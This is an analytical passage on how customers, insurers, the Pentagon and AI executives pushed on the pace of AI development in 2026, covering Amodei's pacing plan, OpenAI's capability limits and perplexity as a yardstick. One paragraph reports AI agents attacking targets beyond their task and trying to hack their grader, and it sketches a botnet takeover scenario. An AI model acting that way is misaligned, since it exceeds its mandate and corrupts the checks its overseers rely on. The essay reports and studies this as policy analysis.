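The effect on developers is less direct. A customer without insurance might ask the developer to accept more liability or insist on a safer product. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not cover some liabilities and that the liability limits in its contracts might not hold up. The warning suggests that the cost worries Anthropic, but companies selling shares have to disclose such risks anyway, and it doesn't show that Anthropic tests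 its models any differently.

Insurers might exclude AI from coverage because they can't estimate the risk, even if the risk turns out to be low. They have few past claims from which to set a price, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Insurers would have more influence over developers if they covered only AI that met a safety standard. Fenwick, another law firm, compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first covered without meaning to, then excluded, and later insured under separate policies. Insurance for AI may be developing in the same way. National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reports that startups and larger insurers are offering specialized policies for generative AI. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

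Suppose an insurance policy for an AI claims agent costs $50,000 a year, or $30,000 if the agent's model has passed an independent safety test. A model that passes would save each customer $20,000 a year, so a developer with 1,000 such customers could charge them up to $20 million a year more in total. The discount would give developers a reason to pass the test even if customers didn't understand it or organize to demand it.

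An insurer cares only about the losses it has to pay. If a policy pays at most $5 million, a $5 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $5 million one, unless it hits many policyholders. Insurance is therefore better suited to encouraging care about mistaken refunds and data leaks than about catastrophes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, among other things. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from its later lawsuit, the Pentagon first objected to these terms in September 2025, when it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

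In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to take Claude for military use. Anthropic was willing to loosen its other restrictions but refused to drop those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

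President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

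Fortune (2026) put the Pentagon's contract at roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The yearly share was even smaller, because the contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth threatened much more of Anthropic's business when he declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

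Some customers became nervous. AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a machine-written summary of figures that Anthropic gave the court, lists a paused deal worth $15 million and two financial firms that would not complete deals worth $80 million unless they could cancel at will. Anthropic also cut its forecast of yearly public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company was estimating its lost business in the billions. Anthropic had a legal interest in showing serious harm, and its total revenue still reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Losing the Pentagon as a customer clearly didn't cripple the company, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

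The Pentagon couldn't easily replace Claude. The military had built it into the Maven Smart System, one of its main AI systems. *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed insiders who said rival models might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. But *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon just as the Pentagon was designating Anthropic a risk.

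The pressure got the Pentagon an offer of looser terms from one developer and a contract with another, but Anthropic kept its last two restrictions. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law didn't yet account for what AI could do with huge amounts of information about Americans. Refusing may also have helped its reputation with staff and other customers. The contract was small, which made refusing easier, but the threat to the rest of Anthropic's business made it much riskier.

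The Pentagon's motives are also disputed. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one, on a designation under a different law, that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

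Fewer restrictions could make military AI safer in some respects. The appeals court worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Once the military is running Claude, the company can't see how it is used, switch it off or enforce its own policy. Its restrictions were contractual promises that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic finding out.

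That weakens the Pentagon's case that the contract terms endangered its operations, but it also makes the terms less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic can still shape a model's behavior before delivery, and the model's training might lead it to refuse an order even if the contract allows it. The Pentagon could test for such refusals itself before using the model.

Other developers saw Anthropic lose its government contracts over two restrictions, which gives them a reason not to propose any of their own, even if the courts eventually side with Anthropic.

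### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

Some of OpenAI's customers pushed in the opposite direction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate on Saturday 28 February, after news of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The data came from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. That weekend, Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app rankings.

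A campaign called QuitGPT encouraged people to quit ChatGPT, and within days it claimed that more than 2.5 million had taken part. The available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT's count | More than 2.5 million people | Includes people who only pledged to leave or shared the campaign online |
| American uninstalls on 28 February | Up 295% in a day | Gives no number of people or cancelled subscriptions |
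| Downloads | Down 13% | Leaves out everyone who already had the app |
| Daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash | 250.5 million | Doesn't show how many had left |

The first figure comes from FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, which also reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using it, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its weekly users. The fall in downloads comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, and the number of daily users from ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

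People may delete the app but keep paying for a subscription, or cancel the subscription but keep using the free version. If all 2.5 million had cancelled subscriptions costing $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, or 2.6 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The actual loss was almost certainly much smaller, and OpenAI's revenue rose by $1 billion in the following quarter. A developer may save money in the short run when free users leave, because it no longer supplies them with computing power, but it also loses people who might have paid later.

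In early March Altman said that OpenAI would add wording to its Pentagon contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He didn't offer to give up the contract. The boycott may have influenced this concession, but he was also under pressure from inside the industry. Later that month, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, so he had reason to worry about losing staff as well as subscribers.

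The campaign also had no single demand that OpenAI could meet. According to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, supporters also objected to America's immigration enforcement agency using similar AI tools, and to the values of the people who control the technology. New wording about surveillance would have given a user who left over immigration no reason to return. Users couldn't check whether the wording was followed either, since they can't see how the military uses a model.

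### Customers who wanted more speed

Many customers want better models sooner. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some of the two companies' startup customers became uneasy when the companies talked about pacing in September 2026. Startups often build a product on a model that is not yet good enough because they expect the next version to be. For example, a startup's bookkeeping agent might finish 60 per cent of its tasks correctly when accountants would pay only for one that finished 90 per cent. If the next model arrived six months late, the startup would have to pay its staff for six more months with few sales.

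The unease doesn't seem to have changed the developers' plans. OpenAI reportedly halted training again that month, and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November. But startups had not yet lost much, because both companies kept releasing improved models during the autumn. They might complain more if the pauses started to delay products, or if Google kept releasing better models while its competitors waited.

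Customers who are unhappy about price could have more effect than those who are worried about safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 per cent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 per cent. One of Anthropic's early investors told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. A developer loses the same revenue whether a company cuts its AI spending out of caution or because the savings are disappointing, but in the second case it will probably respond with a cheaper model rather than a safer one.

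### What gives buyers leverage

Few customers spend enough to influence a leading developer on their own. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers who each paid over $1 million a year. The table compares some possible losses with Anthropic's revenue, assuming the company earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

| Who stops paying | Yearly loss | Share of revenue |
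|---|---|---|
| One customer that pays $1 million a year | $1 million | 0.003% |
| The Pentagon, at the full value of its contract | $100 million | 0.3% |
| 1,000 customers that pay $1 million a year each | $1 billion | 3% |

By the rough calculation in the section on when to adopt, losing 3 per cent of revenue would slow development by less than 1 per cent, even if no other buyer made up the difference. But buyers can still win a particular safety measure if it would cost the developer less than losing their business. A developer that could keep $1 billion of business by paying $10 million for an independent test would be foolish to refuse. It would be much less likely to halt work on its next model to keep the same customers, because it might lose far more than $1 billion by falling behind.

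A threat to leave is also more believable if leaving is easy. ChatGPT's users could switch in minutes, while the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude. Businesses can make leaving easier by keeping their data in a form that other models can use, testing a second supplier and insisting on a right to cancel. The two financial firms in Anthropic's court filing asked for this right because they feared what the government might do next, but a customer could also use it if a model failed a safety test.

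The developer also has to know what would satisfy the buyer, and the buyer has to be able to check whether the developer has done it. Of the five cases, the Pentagon's demand met these conditions best. The Pentagon asked for specific contract wording by a specific date, and could see at once that Anthropic had refused. Opet's request for continuous evidence is closer to what a safety-minded buyer needs, provided the buyer says which evidence it will accept. For example, a customer might ask an AI developer for the results of a named outside test before each new model goes live, and for the right to stay on the old model if the new one does worse.

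Ordinary customers find it harder to act together than a government or an insurer does, because each customer can free-ride on the others' negotiations. Standard terms reduce this problem. A trade association could write one safety clause for its members to put in their contracts, just as many insurers can adopt one ISO form.

Buyers who move to a competitor may reward better behaviour without slowing any developer down. In the same few days, the Pentagon moved from Anthropic to OpenAI while some consumers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Both developers were training more capable models, and most of the money stayed in the industry. Switching can still encourage developers to compete on safety if they can see that safety won or lost them the sale. But to put pressure on the whole industry, buyers would have to set the same condition for every developer and be willing to go without if none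 of them met it.

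## The arguments over developers slowing down

Customers have seldom asked developers to slow down, but in 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies began to argue for it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed case, in essays published in September and November. His critics include people who want AI sooner and people who want its development stopped. Others accept much of his argument but don't think the head of a leading AI company should decide how fast the industry moves.

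### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports his claim for one company. Amodei fears that if nobody restrains this process, models will improve faster than people learn to understand and control them.

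Amodei also treats the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that models will become much more capable, which fits METR's estimate, while their alignment stays the same. The assumption about alignment is a guess, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their controls after the summer.

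Amodei's next premise is that researchers could now make good use of extra time, which he thinks was not true in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

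The comparison with bacteria is reasonable for laboratory research but less so for politics. Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how to use AI. People could have used a pause in 2023 to do that, or to write laws and work out how to enforce them.

A year or two is also far more than his specific measures would provide. By Lifland's estimate, even the 60- to 90-day wait he proposes for legislation would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Most of the extra time would have to come from a general limit on the pace of progress, the least developed part of the plan.

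Amodei's last premise is that developers can slow down together without losing their commercial position, and without the United States losing its lead. The formal models support the claim about commercial position, provided developers can see whether their rivals comply. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, which are reasons to want a slowdown but don't make one easier to achieve.

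### Three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed a plan whose steps need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
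3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for American legislation that Amodei added in November.

| Principle | What a law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
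| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give them roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by making developers wait before a much stronger model helps to build later ones |
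| Pacing | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

Only the last two principles aim to slow every developer. A developer that passed its tests could satisfy the first three without slowing down, so people who oppose a slowdown could still support those three.

Amodei wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. But he thinks voluntary steps spread too. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it is more plausible for a practice that a rival can copy easily than for giving up months of progress. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has the most influence over others but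 speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

### OpenAI's limit on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that developers must keep building smarter AI. But they wanted limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

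The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

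Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, distinguishes the two proposals by their main concerns. Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders with how much smarter than people it becomes. Suppose the best model scores 150 on a capability scale. A speed limit might let scores rise by 10 points a year indefinitely, while a capability limit might hold developers at 160 until researchers could monitor such a model reliably, even if developers reached that score in a month. OpenAI's proposal is close to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms keep to a safety threshold that rises as safety research progresses.

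### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure and published OpenAI's own scores. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Both are lower when the model predicts better. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

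Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well at that level, and models to become better at recognizing tests. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

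Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

The most serious objection to a limit based on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, not what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

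Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic's own faulty environments are one reason for his concern.

OpenAI's published perplexity scores support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. The scores have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now, but developers have already shown that they can make large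 gains without improving it much.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 78, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.78 and 0.60, so only the second would appear to have passed a limit of 0.68. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike a simple limit on perplexity. That doesn't weaken Kaplan's first objection, which rests on comparisons among OpenAI's own models. Developers could largely fix the token problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in a shared test passage, but this would not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

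Kaplan suggests tracking three measures alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all four than loss alone, but rivals would have more to argue about if the measures gave conflicting results.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the computing power used for capability research. Each company would log all its work in hours of chip time and disclose the share that went to capability research. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They argue that basic logging could not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities”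 for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, because this would make evasion harder.

A limit on all computing power used to improve models would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers could not avoid it by moving from one to the other. But they could still learn to use computing power more efficiently. For this reason, one METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers a limit based on perplexity.

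### Whether leaders of the race should set its pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race, had profits to protect and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei proposes that governments require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost his rivals more than his own company. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce existing law aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

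Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to admit those supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply for those jobs, while matching the salaries would make evaluators depend on the industry's money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

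Amodei has answered part of this. In September he called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself is hard to sustain, at least since November. The problem of pay remains, but a regulator could reduce it by collecting a fee from developers, paying the evaluators itself, and barring them from jobs at companies they recently inspected.

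Other critics see pacing as good business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A company that wanted to spend less could present its cuts as caution. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a technology he is unusually well placed to slow down. That contradiction is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would also prefer a slower race but gain nothing by dropping out while the others continue.

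The two companies' proposals fit their interests. A speed limit that let every developer improve at the same rate would preserve the leader's advantage, which would suit Anthropic, the leader on the main indexes in November. A limit on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, which would suit OpenAI. This is a strong reason to have someone else choose the design, though it doesn't prove that either company chose its proposal out of self-interest, and a rule can be good for both its author and the public.

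### China and open-weight models

Amodei's own objection from January remains one of the hardest to answer. In early December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind American developers, so if they alone lost two months, they would lose about two thirds of their lead. A slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would be several times longer than that lead, so American developers would fall behind unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

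He proposes to slow Chinese developers by controlling exports of chips and chip-making equipment and blocking Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. American developers would also have to protect their weights and research secrets better, and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a slowdown in America would slow them too, because they would have weaker models to learn from. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they rely on it, so it would be risky to assume that the gap between American and Chinese developers will stay the same.

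Amodei's answer would also require difficult diplomacy, because the United States would deny China chips while asking for its cooperation on safety. These aims can be compatible, since rivals can share an interest in preventing accidents. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to a runaway system, but it wouldn't show either of them how fast the other was training new ones.

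Slowing closed models could also let open-weight ones catch up, which would give attackers abilities nearly as strong as those of the best models available to defenders. Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months, so a six-week delay would close less than a quarter of that gap.

How much the American lead matters depends on which danger is the main concern. If it is that an authoritarian state will gain a decisive advantage, each month of lead lost increases the danger. But any developer could lose control of its AI, and a longer lead helps with that only if the leader uses it to be more careful.

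### The cost of delayed benefits

Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about slowing down, because they expect catastrophes of different sizes. About 60 million people die each year. If future AI would prevent a third of those deaths, then by a rough calculation, postponing it by a year would cause 20 million deaths. Against a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. But if the catastrophe would kill one million people, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk completely.

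The calculation probably overstates the harm from slowing down. Existing models would stay in use, and new treatments would still need laboratory work and clinical trials, so a one-year delay in better models might postpone cures by less than a year. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an agreement to improve products more slowly could be illegal. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

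Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

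A company can generally delay its own model without breaking antitrust law, as Anthropic did in November, and competitors that independently make similar decisions have not necessarily made an agreement. The legal risk is greater if they negotiate a common limit and promise one another to keep to it, although that would also make their restraint most dependable. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. The experts' reluctance to grant an antitrust exemption is understandable, because companies allowed to meet about safety could also use those meetings to protect their profits.

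### The case for a halt

Some people think pacing is much too weak. If alignment needs decades of work, an extra year or two would mostly postpone disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments should therefore stop its development worldwide. According to Puel, Anthropic employees warned in the week before Amodei's September essay that AI's current course could lead to human extinction.

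Amodei calls a pause or a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely, that its benefits are too large to give up, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could hold the company to that promise only if they knew what evidence would lead it to stop.

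A halt would be simpler to check than a limit like Dean and Larsen's in one respect, because inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone was training a large model. Under the limit, they would have to classify nearly everything a developer's computers do. But a halt would need the agreement of every country with enough advanced chips, since a single holdout could eventually overtake everyone else. Supporters of a halt therefore have to be more optimistic about diplomacy than Amodei is.

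### Disputes about facts and disputes about trust

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mainly about facts, and published measurements have already clarified the dispute by showing that perplexity is informative about a model but a poor limit on its own. Better data could also show how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Whether an extra year of alignment research would prevent a disaster is also a factual question, but nobody can test it in advance. People's answers tend to depend on how hard they think alignment is, and the time spent on it so far has not settled that.

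Karpf's dispute with Amodei is mostly about trust. Even if they agreed on every danger, Karpf would not want Anthropic to design the rules or host the people who check compliance. Audits with legal force could let outsiders verify whether a company had kept its word, but outsiders would still have to trust whoever ran the audits.

Giving governments the power to block a model would still leave a problem of trust, because they could misuse that power. Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon shows why a developer might worry about that. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, which would limit the government's ability to use safety rules against a company it disliked.

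## The arguments over customers slowing adoption

Customers who slow adoption may want to protect themselves, to protect other people, or to make rushing less profitable for developers. These aims depend on different facts, and they don't all require the same kind of restraint. A hospital, for example, can turn down a diagnostic tool because it doubts that the tool works, whatever it thinks about how fast the industry should move.

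### Three reasons to hold back

Restraint protects the adopter if AI's mistakes would harm it more than holding back would. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems, expecting them to replace veteran engineers, but the systems disappointed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that Ford rehired engineers to train the systems and has since returned to the top of J.D. Power's quality rankings. Keeping the engineers until the cameras had been shown to work would have helped Ford. Waiting a year to install the cameras probably would not have, because nobody else was going to test them on Ford's production lines.

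Self-protection is therefore mainly a reason for use-case screening. It justifies waiting only if somebody will soon find out what the customer needs to know, as in the earlier example of an insurer whose agent might have a hidden flaw. It rarely justifies refusing AI permanently, because a use that loses money with this year's model may make money with next year's.

Restraint protects third parties if they bear losses that the adopter doesn't and would be better off with whatever the adopter does instead. Epic, an American health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor discuss it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis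 cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that nobody has noticed.

A hospital could have protected its patients by checking the tool on their records before relying on it. A hospital that couldn't check it had good reason to refuse it. Waiting would have protected patients only until the hospital started using the tool, unless someone tested it in the meantime. Courts can also make adopters compensate other people for their losses. The business magazine Raconteur reported in 2024 that Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

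Making it less profitable to rush is the most ambitious aim. For this to work, buyers have to withhold a lot of money, other buyers mustn't replace it, and developers have to know what would win it back. With the illustrative figures used earlier, buyers with 5 per cent of demand would slow development by only about two days a year, and a developer that expects them to buy later loses little by rushing. Screening does even less if the customer pays full price for a restricted agent. Refusing to buy works better, provided the buyer states a condition, applies it to every developer and buys from one that meets it.

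Narayanan and Kapoor offer some encouragement from self-driving cars, where they believe safety helped decide which companies succeeded. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and fell behind after losing its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But the authorities took away Cruise's licence, so the case is better evidence for licensing than for the power of customers.

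### Whether companies already move too slowly

In Lichtenberg's article, Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, wants American companies outside the leading AI laboratories to speed up. According to the article, these companies are slow because of caution, self-protection and a shortage of skilled people, and they have competitors who "won't wait".

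The point about self-protection is good. A manager may lose their job for approving an agent that leaks customers' data, but will probably never hear about the savings the company missed if they delay a useful agent for a year. Managers will therefore tend to wait too long.

However, pressure from boards can have the opposite effect. McManus cites a survey in which 65 per cent of public company directors ranked AI as the top issue on their boards' agendas. A manager whose board wants to see AI may approve an agent too early. The article's other figures suggest that companies are unprepared rather than slow. Only 22 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their boards oversee AI, and only 29 per cent of leaders said their boards had the right expertise to advise on it. McManus also uses Ford to show that rushing is expensive, so the advice is more cautious than the headline. McManus runs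 a firm that advises boards and investors on AI, and it benefits from urgency about AI.

How much a company should fear its competitors depends on whether it can catch up later. Suppose a rival cuts its costs this year with an AI agent. A company that waits can buy the same agent next year, perhaps in a better and cheaper version, and lose only a year's savings. It loses more if the rival wins customers who never come back, or if AI saves money only after a company has reorganized its work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their plants around production lines. A company that expects AI to require such changes should start experimenting early, but it can do so without putting an agent in charge of payments.

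Some people also argue that restraint is pointless because the harm will happen anyway, as an opinion piece in Raconteur did in 2024. This is roughly true of the race among developers, where another buyer's order can replace the one that a cautious buyer withholds. But a hospital that keeps a faulty sepsis tool off its wards makes its own patients safer, even if every other hospital buys the tool.

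### What people lose by waiting

Colonoscopy is a well-measured example of how delaying adoption can harm patients. AI can point out polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, while the doctor examines the patient. According to Medicine@Brown, American regulators have approved about half a dozen of these algorithms, and randomized controlled trials show that they improve detection rates by up to 30 per cent. If doctors on their own find polyps in 300 of every 1,000 patients, they would find them in 390 with the largest improvement. A hospital that examined 1,000 people during a year of waiting could therefore send home 90 whose polyps AI would have caught.

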